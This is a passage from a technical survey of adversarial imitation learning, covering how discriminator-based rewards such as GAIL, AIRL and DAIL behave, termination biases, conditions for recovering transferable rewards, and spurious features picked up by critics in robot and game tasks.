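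A positive reward can also make a method look better than it is. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls, Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5 for every pair, so the learner earned 0.69 for each step it stayed upright. Without demonstrations or a trained critic, it still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than behavioural cloning.

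### Giving the end of an episode a learned reward

Most software gives no reward after an episode ends, which is the same as giving a reward of zero for every later step. This encourages the learner to end episodes early if the other rewards are negative and to prolong them if they are positive. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* fixes this by having the discriminator also score what comes after the end. A finished episode moves into an absorbing state, which leads only back to itself. The software marks this state by setting an extra input to 1 and all the other inputs to 0, and adds it to both the expert's and the learner's data. The discriminator then learns how much time the expert spends there and scores it like any other state.

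In the three-state example, the expert now spends 98.0% of its discounted time in the absorbing state, and the learner that takes the detour spends 96.1%. The discriminator's output in that state is slightly above one half, so each step after the episode ends earns a reward of about 0.703. The direct route now earns 70.0 and the detour 69.0, so finishing promptly is better under the same reward function.

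The repair also works in the other direction. An expert who never leaves the road never enters the absorbing state. If the discriminator gives that state $D = 0.01$, the beginner loses about 46 by swerving off under either of the rewards that can be negative, twice the loss from driving on. The value of the absorbing state has a closed form, $r/(1-\gamma)$ for a reward of $r$ per step, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that using this formula directly made training much less stable than learning the value from data.

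They tested the repair on a simulated Kuka robot arm, with demonstrations from a person who controlled the gripper through a virtual reality headset. The tasks were to reach a given block in as few frames as possible and to push one block next to another. With the reward $-\ln(1-D)$ and no absorbing state, the learner failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations, but it learned quickly with the repair. The full method also needed about ten times fewer interactions with the environment than GAIL, largely because it reuses old data.

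Orsini and colleagues provide broader evidence from more than 500,000 agents, trained with randomly drawn settings on ten tasks. Without absorbing states, $-\ln(1-D)$ did much better than the other rewards on the five tasks where episodes vary in length and longer ones go with better behaviour. Adding absorbing states removed this lead, so most of it came from the sign of the reward. With absorbing states, the log density ratio did best on every task with demonstrations from a trained program, while $-\ln(1-D)$ did best with human demonstrations. FAIRL's reward was clearly the worst, probably because of its exponential term.

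Absorbing states are still used with other kinds of learned rewards. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (Scherer, Watson and colleagues, 2026) derives a reward from a cloned policy rather than a discriminator, and the robot enters an absorbing state when it completes its task.

### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to running with a humanoid body that has 376 sensor readings and 17 controls. The experts were policies trained by TRPO on each task's true cost. Each recorded trajectory had about 50 state-action pairs, and the learners received between one and 240 trajectories, depending on the task. The table gives average scores on four of the tasks; higher scores are better.

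| Task and number of trajectories | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner), 4 | −282 | 4,463 | −494 | 4,516 |
| Ant (four-legged walker), 4 | −70 | 4,228 | 1,612 | 3,187 |
| Humanoid, 80 | 123 | 9,575 | 1,397 | 10,201 |
| Humanoid, 240 | 123 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 10,362 |
| Reacher (two-jointed arm), 4 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −11.0 | −67.2 |
| Reacher, 18 | −43.2 | −4.1 | −4.8 | −8.3 |

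On the larger physics tasks other than Reacher, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, on a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%. On Humanoid, cloning stayed below 60% even with the most data, and the two critics with fixed features ended at a little over half the expert's score. On Reacher, cloning beat GAIL with 4 and 18 trajectories and roughly matched it with 11. With 4 trajectories, GAIL scored below a random policy.

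Two features of the setup favoured GAIL. First, the researchers thinned out the recordings to make the tasks harder. Kostrikov and colleagues, who did the same by keeping one step in 20, remark that cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full recordings. Second, episodes of Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid end when the robot falls, so an always-positive reward helps on these tasks whatever the discriminator has learned. This survival bias cannot explain the result on HalfCheetah, where episodes have a fixed length. GAIL matched the expert there from four short recordings, while cloning did worse than random actions.

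GAIL needed much more data from the simulator than from the expert. It used 25 million simulated state-action pairs on HalfCheetah and 75 million on Humanoid, while the smallest expert datasets for these tasks had 200 and 4,000 pairs. Ho and Ermon describe this amount of simulation as comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true cost function, so GAIL removed the need to write a reward without making reinforcement learning more efficient. Ho and Ermon expected that starting from a cloned policy would speed up training considerably. Orsini and colleagues later tried this and found little gain on most tasks, because updates from an untrained discriminator and value network quickly degraded the cloned policy.

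### Searching for a better reward function

Researchers derived most of the rewards above from a divergence and then tested how well those rewards worked in training. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, reversed the order. They divide adversarial imitation into two stages, estimating the density ratio and assigning a reward to it, and note that most research had addressed the first. They left the discriminator and the reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged and searched automatically for a function from the log density ratio $\ell$ to a reward.

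The evolutionary search starts with four known reward functions, those of GAIL, AIRL and FAIRL and the plain $\ln D$, each written as a few lines of Python. In every generation, the program draws 20 pairs of functions and gives each pair, with its scores, to the language model GPT-4.1-mini, which writes a new function meant to combine their strengths. The program then uses each new function as the reward in a complete imitation run with 16 random seeds. The function's score is the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, which measures how far one set of state-action pairs would have to move to coincide with the other. The ten best functions survive. Ten generations, or 200 functions, took about three hours on a miniature version of the Atari game Space Invaders.

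The winner was

$$r(\ell) = \tfrac12\,\sigma(\ell)\,\bigl(\tanh \ell + 1\bigr),$$

where $\sigma(\ell) = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$ is the discriminator's output $D$. The function rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape. For the density ratios in the earlier table (3, 1 and 1/3), it gives 0.675, 0.25 and 0.025, so it falls off much faster than $D$ once the learner goes somewhere more often than the expert. Chirra and colleagues call imitation learning with this reward DAIL, for discovered adversarial imitation learning. On Space Invaders, it cut the distance to the expert by 20% and raised the score by 12.5% compared with GAIL, the best of the four starting functions.

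They then tested DAIL on seven environments not used in the search: two miniature Atari games (Asterix and Breakout) and five robot tasks in the Brax simulator (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker and Reacher). The learner had ten demonstrations of each, with only every 20th step kept. On a scale where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the expert, DAIL scored 0.66 on Asterix, 1.01 on Breakout and between 0.63 and 1.65 on the robot tasks. It had the best average in both groups, although AIRL's reward had a slightly higher median on the robot tasks and scored highest on Reacher. In a separate comparison on four robot tasks, behavioural cloning scored between 0.04 and 0.23, while DAIL scored at least 0.88.

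The advantage over GAIL depends on how the designer regularises the discriminator to keep it from fitting the data too closely. The table gives average scores over the three Atari games, including the one used for the search.

| Regularisation of the discriminator | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |
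| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The search used a gradient penalty, so DAIL's lead with that penalty is the least surprising. GAIL was slightly ahead without regularisation, and with weight decay it achieved the best Asterix score under any setting, 1.44. A designer who can tune the discriminator may therefore gain as much from doing so as from using a new reward function.

Chirra and colleagues also compared DAIL with rewards derived from three other divergences (Pearson, squared Hellinger and total variation). All three scored about zero on both Atari test games but at least 0.86 on Reacher, where DAIL scored 0.63. These rewards are negative wherever the learner goes more often than the expert. Termination bias probably explains the contrast, because episodes in the Atari games can end early, while those in the robot tasks all last 1,000 steps. The researchers give the same explanation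 for the poor results of AIRL's reward on the Atari games, which fits the warning that a reward that can be positive or negative is mostly negative at first.

They think DAIL works because it nearly eliminates the small rewards that GAIL gives for bad behaviour, which add noise to the learning signal. They found that most log density ratios during training lie between −1 and 0, with a tail down to about −2 that they associate with nearly random behaviour. At −2, GAIL's reward is 0.13, or 18% of its reward for a perfect match, while DAIL's is 0.002, less than 1% of its own reward for a match. An experiment on Space Invaders supports this explanation. The full function did best, its $\tanh$ part alone came second, and $\sigma(\ell)$ alone, the reward that Damani and colleagues chose for language models, came last. A second search on the same game found functions of similar shape, and a search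 on Breakout produced the same function, up to a factor of two, among its five best.

The discovered function does not correspond to any valid divergence, so no theorem guarantees that the learner will match the expert. It is also always positive, and it was found in a game where staying alive generally helps. In the three-state example, with no absorbing state, the function gives 0.78 for the direct route and 1.01 for the detour, so a learner trained on it would still have a reason to loop.

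## Recovering a reward that still works when the environment changes

GAIL's discriminator gives a useful reward only while the learner is still making mistakes. Once the learner matches the expert, the discriminator's best output is one half for every state and action they visit, so GAIL's reward is the same for all of them. A new learner trained on this reward would have no basis for choosing one action over another. The classification loss does not constrain the output for states and actions that neither the learner nor the expert visits. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) therefore describes GAIL as a method that recovers the expert's policy but not a reward.

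A policy is enough if the learner stays in the environment where it trained. If a wall moves or a robot loses a leg, the expert's old actions may no longer achieve what the expert wanted, and the learner needs a reward to work out new actions.

### Building the reward into the discriminator

*A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) presents a way to keep the reward from becoming flat. It starts from maximum-entropy IRL, which assumes the expert usually follows high-reward trajectories but sometimes follows worse ones. A trajectory $\tau$ is the whole sequence of states and actions in a run, and $R(\tau)$ is its total reward. The expert follows $\tau$ with probability $e^{R(\tau)}/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one, so one extra unit of reward makes a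 trajectory 2.72 times as likely.

An ordinary discriminator has to learn the whole of its best output, $p/(p+q)$, from examples. But the training program knows how likely its own policy is to choose each action, so it can calculate the learner's part, $q(\tau)$, and the network only has to learn the expert's. Finn and colleagues write the result with costs. In terms of rewards, as Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present it, the discriminator is

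$$D(\tau) = \frac{e^{R(\tau)}/Z}{e^{R(\tau)}/Z + q(\tau)}.$$

Suppose the expert takes a certain route with probability 0.6. The discriminator's best output is 0.75 when the learner takes that route with probability 0.2, and it falls to 0.5 when the learner also reaches 0.6. The learned part, $e^{R}/Z$, should be 0.6 in both cases, so the differences in reward between routes remain even when the output reaches one half.

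Finn and colleagues prove that training this discriminator is equivalent to maximum-likelihood IRL, which finds the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The hard part is computing $Z$, a sum over every trajectory the environment allows. The value of $Z$ that minimises the classification loss is an estimate of this sum from sampled trajectories. At that value, changing the reward's parameters affects the classification loss exactly as it affects the likelihood.

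Their paper was theoretical, and when Fu and colleagues tried the method, it trained badly. A discriminator that classifies whole trajectories gets only one positive example from each demonstration, so it easily overfitted with 50 demonstrations. On the simulated Ant, the learner scored 461, compared with 1,359 for GAIL and 1,538 for the expert.

### Scoring one transition at a time

AIRL, the method that Fu and colleagues proposed instead, judges single transitions from a state $s$ through an action $a$ to the next state $s'$:

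$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')} + \pi(a \mid s)}, \qquad f(s,a,s') = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s).$$

Here $g(s)$ stands for the expert's reward in a state, and $h(s)$ for the state's value, the return the expert can expect from there onwards. The two terms with $h$ together shape the reward without changing the best policy. After training, one keeps $g$ and discards $h$.

The learner's reward is $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, which equals $f(s,a,s') - \ln \pi(a \mid s)$. The term $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$ is larger for actions that the policy rarely takes, so it acts as a bonus for randomness. Training alternates between the policy and the discriminator as in GAIL, but Fu and colleagues also train the discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. Without them, the reward tends to stop discouraging the mistakes of earlier policies, and a new learner that repeats those mistakes gets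 little guidance.

AIRL's formula for single transitions does not strictly follow from the one for trajectories. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that a true classifier of transitions would have to account for all the times and histories that can lead to the same transition, which AIRL's formula leaves out. The formula is instead justified because it gives the policy the right objective and, once the policy is optimal for the current reward, gives the discriminator the right gradient.

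When the game reaches its saddle point, the output is one half, so $e^f$ must equal the expert's probability of taking the action, and $f = \ln \pi_E(a \mid s)$. In the maximum-entropy model, this logarithm equals the action's advantage, $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the value of the state, including the randomness bonus, and $Q(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ first and acting optimally afterwards. Kang stresses that the advantage contains no more information than a table of how often the expert takes each action in each state. Getting a reward out of it requires a further argument about which part is immediate reward and which part is future value.

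### Two buttons

Suppose an agent is in a start room with two buttons. Button $a$ leads to a goal room, where it earns a reward of 1, and button $b$ leads to an empty room, where it earns nothing. The run then ends, and rewards are not discounted. An expert in the maximum-entropy model presses $a$ with probability $e^1/(e^1+e^0) = 0.73$. The table shows how AIRL's formula can account for this probability with the true reward as $g$ and the true values as $h$.

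| Transition | $g(s)$ | $h(s')$ | $h(s)$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press $a$, go to goal room | 0 | 1 | 1.31 | −0.31 |
| Press $b$, go to empty room | 0 | 0 | 1.31 | −1.31 |
| Leave goal room | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leave empty room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The scores for the two buttons are the logarithms of 0.73 and 0.27, as they should be.

A reward of 0 for pressing $a$, −1 for pressing $b$ and 0 for either room fits just as well. Only the difference between the buttons affects the expert's choice, and that difference is still 1. This second reward is the true one plus a shaping term based on room scores, which are 1 for the start and goal rooms and 0 for the empty room. Pressing $b$ loses a point because the empty room has a lower score than the start room.

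Swapping the wires makes $b$ lead to the goal. A learner trained on the action reward still presses $a$ with probability 0.73, so it reaches the goal only 27% of the time. A learner trained on the state reward presses $b$ and reaches the goal 73% of the time. The shaping term did no harm while $a$ led to the goal, but the action reward still gives the button the value of its old destination. Fu and colleagues call a reward disentangled if it gives the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of dynamics considered.

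### When AIRL recovers the true reward

Fu and colleagues prove that if the true reward depends only on the state, any reward that is disentangled for all possible dynamics must also depend only on the state. They also prove that AIRL can find such a reward. Kang restates this second result with every condition written out:

1. The true reward is a function $r(s)$ of the current state.
2. The learned functions $g$ and $h$ depend only on the state.
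3. The dynamics are deterministic, so each action in each state has one possible outcome.
4. The dynamics are decomposable. Call two states linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Every state must be reachable in one step from some state, and a chain of links must join any two states.
5. Training reaches the exact saddle point, where $f$ equals the expert's advantage on every possible transition.

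Then $h(s) = V(s) + c$ and $g(s) = r(s) + (1-\gamma)c$ for some constant $c$. The constant does not affect which policy is best unless the learner can end a run early, in which case it can reintroduce the survival and termination biases described in the previous section.

The first two conditions rule out the action reward in the button example. If $g$ may depend on the action, one can choose any $h$ and adjust $g$ to compensate. With $h = 0$, for example, $g$ becomes −0.31 for one button and −1.31 for the other. Kang cites proofs that, for an expert in the maximum-entropy model, this freedom to add shaping terms is the only ambiguity. A state-only $g$ removes it, but requires assuming that actions carry no reward or penalty of their own. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 survey, notes that this assumption rarely holds in economics, where what people gain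 usually depends on what they choose.

Random dynamics cause two problems. The first is that the advantage depends only on the state and action, while AIRL's $f$ also depends on the next state, so in general the two cannot be equal on every transition. A learned model can fix this by predicting the average of $h(s')$ over possible next states, which then replaces $h(s')$ in $f$. The second problem, which Kang shows, is that the reward may still be ambiguous after this fix. Suppose button $a$ now leads to room X or room Y with equal probability, and button $b$ always leads to room Z. From the expert's choice, one can infer only the average value of X and Y. If $h$ is 1 too high in X and 1 too low in Y, the average is still right, and $g$ can absorb the error. If each room then leads back to the start or repeats itself with equal probability, and $\gamma = 0.9$, the learned reward is 0.55 too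 high in X and 0.55 too low in Y. This error has no effect until a new environment lets the learner choose between X and Y. To rule out such errors, the actions must lead to sufficiently varied mixtures of next states.

This example meets the linking condition, so decomposability alone is not enough when the dynamics are random. Fu and colleagues do not require determinism in one of their theorems, but in its proof they assume that equal averages over next states imply that every next state has the same value.

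Missing links can do more damage. Suppose the original button game repeats, with both rooms leading back to the start, so that the agent alternates between the start and one of the rooms. No state leads to both the start and a room, so the chain of links is broken. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 in the start room, −8 in the goal room and −9 in the empty room explains the expert's choices. In the training environment the extra points cancel, because every visit to the start is followed by a visit to a room. But if a third button lets the agent wait at the start, waiting forever earns 100 under the learned reward, while going back and forth to the goal earns 14.7. The agent would therefore wait, although waiting earns nothing under the true reward. Had the expert been able to wait, the start would have been linked to both rooms and this reward would not have fitted the expert's choices.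 Fu and colleagues mention adding such self-transitions as one way to meet the condition.

The last condition is that the policy has matched the expert and the network can represent the best discriminator. Otherwise, $f$ reflects the current state of adversarial training, and splitting it into $g$ and $h$ does not recover the true reward.

Economists avoid several of these conditions by using an action in each state, called the anchor, whose reward they already know. In a classic model of bus maintenance, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Given the anchor, the dynamics and the discount factor, the expert's choice probabilities determine the reward of every other action, even when the dynamics are random. Kang prefers this approach, but it requires someone to supply the known rewards.

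### AIRL's transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on random environments with 16 states, four actions, and a reward in only one state. With a state-only $g$, the method recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a learner trained on that reward performed optimally after the dynamics changed. When $g$ could also depend on the action, the learner did only slightly better than random.

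They drew the transition probabilities at random, so the method seems to work beyond the deterministic case their theorem covers. Kang's analysis suggests this is because an error in $h$ goes undetected only if its average is the same for all four actions in every state, which imposes 48 equations on 16 unknown values. With random probabilities, a constant error is almost certainly the only solution.

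In the second test, a point had to reach a goal in a small maze. The passage through the wall was on one side during training and on the other side afterwards. State-only AIRL was the only method that reached the goal consistently. When $g$ could depend on the action, the learned reward favoured the old path, which was now blocked.

In the third test, the researchers shrank and disabled the Ant's two front legs after training, and a new policy had to learn to move forward with the changed body.

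| What they carried over to the disabled Ant | Score |
|---|---|
| True reward | 315.5 |
| State-only AIRL reward | 130.3 |
| Finn and colleagues' trajectory-based reward, state-only | −43.4 |
| The same, with actions | −44.8 |
| GAIL's policy | −58.8 |

With AIRL's reward, the Ant learned to turn and crawl forward on its hind legs, while the other imitation methods did not move it forward at all. It still scored less than half of what it did when trained on the true reward. The comparison with GAIL is also uneven, because GAIL's policy was not retrained on the new body.

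Restricting the reward to states made imitation worse in the original environment. On HalfCheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 when $g$ could depend on the action and 892 when it could depend only on the state, compared with 1,811 for the expert. One possible reason is that hand-written rewards for simulated robots often penalize effort, as Yu and colleagues describe for a walking task, and a function of the state alone cannot represent that penalty.

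### Demonstrations from several environments

Another way to remove the ambiguity is to watch the expert in more than one environment. If the expert presses $a$ before the wires are swapped and $b$ afterwards, no fixed reward for the buttons alone can explain both. Earlier theorems showed that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics can be enough if we know the expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) proves that the same conditions do not guarantee transfer when we have only demonstrations.

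Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments the expert should demonstrate in. Their method tracks which aspects of the reward are still uncertain and requests the next demonstration where the expert's choices would be most informative about them. They tested it on random environments with 20 states and five actions. Each method received 100 demonstrations from one or more of ten training environments and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest loss of return in any new environment, multiplied by 100, for two kinds of training set. The environments differed from each other to a similar degree in one kind and unevenly in the other.

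| Method | Similar differences | Uneven differences |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, environments chosen actively | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| IRL, environments taken in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |

For every new environment, the researchers trained a new policy on each learned reward, including GAIL's, but left the cloned policy unchanged. GAIL did worst, as one would expect if its discriminator provides no lasting reward. IRL from a single environment also did worse than cloning. Its rewards could depend on the action, so the shaping ambiguity remained. Inferring a reward evidently works no better than copying actions unless something resolves that ambiguity.

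In a second test with 100 random mazes, active selection needed 20 demonstrations to match what taking the mazes in turn achieved with 100. It often chose mazes with no way to reach any goal. An expert in such a maze wanders evenly, which reveals that no ordinary square is worth more than another. All these environments were small enough to solve exactly, and Villin and colleagues leave larger ones to future work. (Adversaries that change the dynamics while a policy trains, the subject of a later section, aim for robustness without necessarily recovering a reward.)

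### Adding supervised losses to AIRL

Later researchers have extended AIRL in several directions, including language-model reasoning, which a later section covers. *Hybrid-AIRL* (Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, 2026) applies it where the true reward comes too rarely to learn from easily. The learned reward can depend on the action, so AIRL's transfer theorem does not apply. The experiments test whether the reward can train a new agent in the same environment, which is easier than transferring to a changed one.

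Hybrid-AIRL adds the behavioural-cloning loss to AIRL's policy objective. If the true rewards for the demonstrations are available, it also trains $f$ to predict them. Cloning quickly makes the learner resemble the expert, which might leave the discriminator with too few bad actions to train on, so the method adds random noise to the learner's actions before passing them to the discriminator.

Silue and colleagues tested Hybrid-AIRL on six standard control tasks, and it matched or beat AIRL on all of them. The difference is clearest in MountainCar, where a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. AIRL's reward strongly favoured pushing right, and a new agent trained on it never learned to rock. A new agent trained on Hybrid-AIRL's reward reached the top. A weight of about 0.1 on the cloning loss was enough for most of the improvement, while a weight of 1 removed the adversarial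 game and made performance worse. Training on true rewards also helped in this task, but IRL is mostly meant for problems where the true reward is unavailable.

Their harder test was two-player limit Texas hold'em poker. The demonstrations were more than a million decisions by strong amateurs and professionals in online games, excluding folds because folded cards stay hidden. The researchers trained one agent on each learned reward and played it against a standard agent trained only on the money won or lost. Over a million simulated tournaments, the agent with AIRL's reward lost 693 thousandths of a big blind per hand, and the agent with Hybrid-AIRL's reward won 96. Professionals consider a margin of 50 sizeable. The poker result used no true rewards, so it is stronger evidence than MountainCar that the cloning loss and the noise help. But the agents had trained against an opponent that played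 at random, so the margin may not carry over to games against good players.

### Planning with the learned reward

*Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (Han, Bao and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICLR 2026) uses a planner instead of a policy network. At each step, the agent samples many short action sequences and uses a model of the environment to predict the states that each would produce. It scores these states with the learned reward and adds an estimate of the final state's value. It then combines the sequences, giving more weight to the higher-scoring ones, carries out the first action and plans again. The discriminator trains on the transitions that this planner produces and takes only states as input, so the demonstrations need not record the expert's actions.

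The reward is $\ln D - \ln(1-D)$, as in AIRL, but the discriminator has no policy term and no separate $g$ and $h$. This reward would be zero everywhere at a perfect match, so AIRL's theorem gives no guarantee here either. The method relies on the reward still being informative when training stops.

Han and colleagues gave the learner four demonstrations of a simulated driving task, all starting within a metre of the same point, then placed the car at random in a square 40 metres wide. The planner reached the goal from many more starting points than GAIL's policy did, although it looked at most three metres ahead. When it had to learn its own model of the car, it still did better than GAIL but took longer routes. AIRL did not learn the driving task at all. On the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart, the planner had no clear advantage.

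They also trained each method in simulation, using one recorded drive of a small real car, and then ran the resulting policies on the car without further training. The table covers each method's best five laps. The expert averaged 1.0 m/s.

| Method | Mean distance from path | Largest distance | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL's policy | 0.56 m | 1.29 m | 0.37 m/s |
| GAIL's reward, used by a planner | 0.37 m | 1.28 m | 0.30 m/s |
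| Planner during training and driving | 0.17 m | 0.76 m | 0.70 m/s |

The first two rows use the same learned reward, so the second row's smaller mean error comes from planning with that reward, helped by some hand tuning. GAIL had not reliably matched the expert even in simulation, which would explain why its discriminator's output still varied enough to guide a planner. In the full method, the learned costs on the real car's data all lay between −0.022 and −0.018, compared with a range of −3 to 3 for simulated demonstrations. Han and colleagues attribute this narrow range to the ambiguity of a single drive with incomplete measurements. Even these small differences were enough for the planner to follow the path.

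## What the critic is shown and which features it picks up

A discriminator can use any difference between the expert's data and the learner's, even one unrelated to the task. If the expert's driving was filmed in sunshine and the learner drives under cloud, the discriminator can tell them apart by brightness just as it can by steering. The learner cannot change the weather, so the part of its reward that depends on brightness does not help it learn to drive.

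An irrelevant feature, such as image brightness, can also weaken the reward for useful behavior. Suppose the expert steers well 75% of the time and the learner 25%. With steering as the only input, the best discriminator gives GAIL rewards of 1.39 for good steering and 0.29 for bad, a gap of 1.10. Now add brightness, with 90% of the expert's images bright and 90% of the learner's dark. The gap, averaged over the learner's images, falls to 0.42. If both percentages rise to 99%, it falls to 0.05. Using the log density ratio as the reward avoids this in theory, because brightness then adds the same amount to the rewards for good and bad steering. In practice, a network that can classify nearly every image by brightness has almost no loss left to reduce by learning about steering.

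In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) found this problem in simulated robot arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations. GAIL with an added early-stopping rule could learn to lift a red block, but it failed when the researchers placed two irrelevant blocks on the table. The discriminator had memorised the 100 starting layouts in the demonstrations. It gave outputs near 1 for those demonstrations but below 0.5 for 25 new ones of the same skill. GAIL did much better when the learner's training runs began from the expert's layouts, so that layout no longer identified the expert.

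The problem tends to grow as the learner improves. Once the learner moves like the expert, the discriminator can no longer use movement to tell their data apart, so it has to rely on whatever differences remain. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) warns that the learner may then settle in states that don't correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

### What different inputs reveal

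The designer's main control over this is the choice of what the critic receives.

| Input | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| State and action | A wrong action in a familiar state | How behaviour develops over several steps |
| Single state or image | Unusual positions and poses | Which action led there, and often the direction of movement |
| Two successive states | Movement, without recorded actions | Differences between actions with the same effect; longer patterns |
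| Window of several steps | Rhythm, timing and recovery from a disturbance | Patterns longer than the window |
| Learned features of any of these | Whatever the network extracts | Whatever the network discards |

A car reversing along a route passes through the same positions as a car driving forwards along it in the opposite direction. A critic that receives one position at a time cannot detect which way either car is moving, so it needs at least two successive positions. Longer windows contain more information, but they also give the critic more inputs in which to find accidental differences between the expert's data and the learner's.

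Actions are informative to the critic only if the expert's actions are recorded and mean the same thing for the learner. The critic can also use actions as a shortcut if the expert and learner differ in some habit that has little to do with skill.

### A useful feature and a poor reward

*KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) tests imitation methods on Klask, a table game in which each player steers a peg with a magnet under the board. A player scores by knocking the ball into the opponent's goal, and loses the point if their peg falls into their own goal. The robotic version costs under $2,500 and has a matching simulator. The state is 12 numbers giving the positions and velocities of the ball and both pegs, and an action sets a peg's velocity. The data include 27 minutes of human play on the robot and five million steps by a trained program playing against itself.

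GAIL was trained for about five million steps. The discriminator's loss was about 0.68 and its accuracy 55–60%, close to the 0.69 and 50% that guessing would give. A learner that had matched the expert would produce similar figures, but this one drifted to the centre and stayed passive. When it played itself, 20.1% of episodes ended with a peg in its own goal, compared with 15.7% for a cloned policy.

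Sohm and colleagues also report a goals ratio in self-play of 1.14 for GAIL and 1.05 for cloning, but a policy playing its own copy should score about 1 however good it is. When the two methods played each other, the ratio was 1.36, apparently in GAIL's favour. GAIL was therefore a weak player but not clearly worse than cloning. Each result comes from a single trained policy.

To find out what the discriminator had learned, the researchers took the expert's recorded states and changed only the distance between peg and ball. The output fell steadily as the distance grew, with a rank correlation of −1. Staying close to the ball is sensible, and the expert program's own training reward had included a term for it. But rank correlation doesn't measure the size of a change, and the output fell only from 0.52 to 0.50 over the whole range of distances. Under GAIL's usual reward, the policy would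 receive 0.74 per step beside the ball and 0.69 far from it, and small variations in the rest of the reward could easily hide that difference.

The expert program and the learner also differed in the size of their actions. The expert's commands never exceeded 0.2 m/s in either direction, while the learner could command 1 m/s and did so on 99.65% of steps. Sohm and colleagues suggest that the discriminator may have told them apart by this alone, but they leave the cause of the failure open. The discriminator's accuracy fits that explanation badly, since a classifier that made full use of action size would almost never be wrong. A reward that penalised large commands should also have made them rarer. The discriminator may not have fully learned the difference because the researchers froze it whenever its accuracy on the learner's samples passed 75%.

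Even a strong reward for closeness would not teach the whole game. The discriminator scored one state and action at a time, so its input never covered a shot from approach to finish. Sohm and colleagues propose adding a history of observations. Until that is done, they suggest probing discriminators like this one for ideas when writing a reward by hand.

As the data for cloning grew from 80,000 to five million steps, the share of variance it explained in the expert's actions rose from 0.44 to 0.67. In play, however, it stayed about 0.015 goals per episode behind the expert at every data size, which suggests that its errors compounded. The policy cloned from the most data also ran on the physical robot, where it engaged the ball 31% less often than the expert program. The researchers did not run GAIL on the robot because its commands were five times larger than those used to fit their motor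 model. Starting reinforcement learning from a cloned policy cut the share of episodes ending with a peg in its own goal from 34% to 13% when goals were the only reward, but had no detectable effect with a more detailed reward.

### Motion priors

Recordings of human movement contain poses but not the forces that produced them, so a critic trained on them cannot use actions. *AMP* (adversarial motion priors; Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2021) instead gives the critic two successive states. The learner receives a hand-written task reward for what the character does, such as progress towards a target, and an equally weighted style reward from the critic for how it moves.

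The designers chose discriminator inputs that describe little besides style: the speed and rotation of the pelvis, the angles and speeds of the joints, and the positions of the hands and feet, measured relative to the character's own body. The inputs leave out the character's location and goal, so the discriminator cannot penalise it for walking somewhere the recorded person never went. One trained discriminator can therefore serve several tasks.

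Instead of a probability, the discriminator outputs a score $u$, and it trains by least squares to give 1 to recorded movements and −1 to the learner's. The style reward is

$$\max\bigl[0,\;1-\tfrac14(u-1)^2\bigr],$$

which is 1 for a score of 1, 0.75 for a score of 0 and 0 for a score of −1. Simulated humanoids learned to cross obstacle courses and to walk up to a target and punch it, changing from one kind of movement to another without a planner to select clips. Each policy needed 100 to 300 million simulated steps, or 30 to 140 hours on 16 processor cores.

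Others have since used motion priors on four-legged robots. In *ADP*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that poses are the wrong thing to match when a robot must recover from a push. A push immediately changes the robot's momentum and the forces under its feet, but its joints don't move noticeably until later. In their simulations, measurements of momentum and force took 20 milliseconds to reach half of their peak response to a push, while joint measurements took 160 milliseconds.

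Adversarial dynamics priors (ADP) keeps AMP's loss and reward but changes the discriminator's inputs. At each step, the discriminator receives the robot's angular momentum, the velocity of its centre of mass, the force on each foot and whether each foot is touching the ground. It also receives the commanded speed and the robot's error in following it, and it scores eight steps together. The reference data come from an optimiser that plans walks for a simplified robot, a single rigid body supported by forces at two feet.

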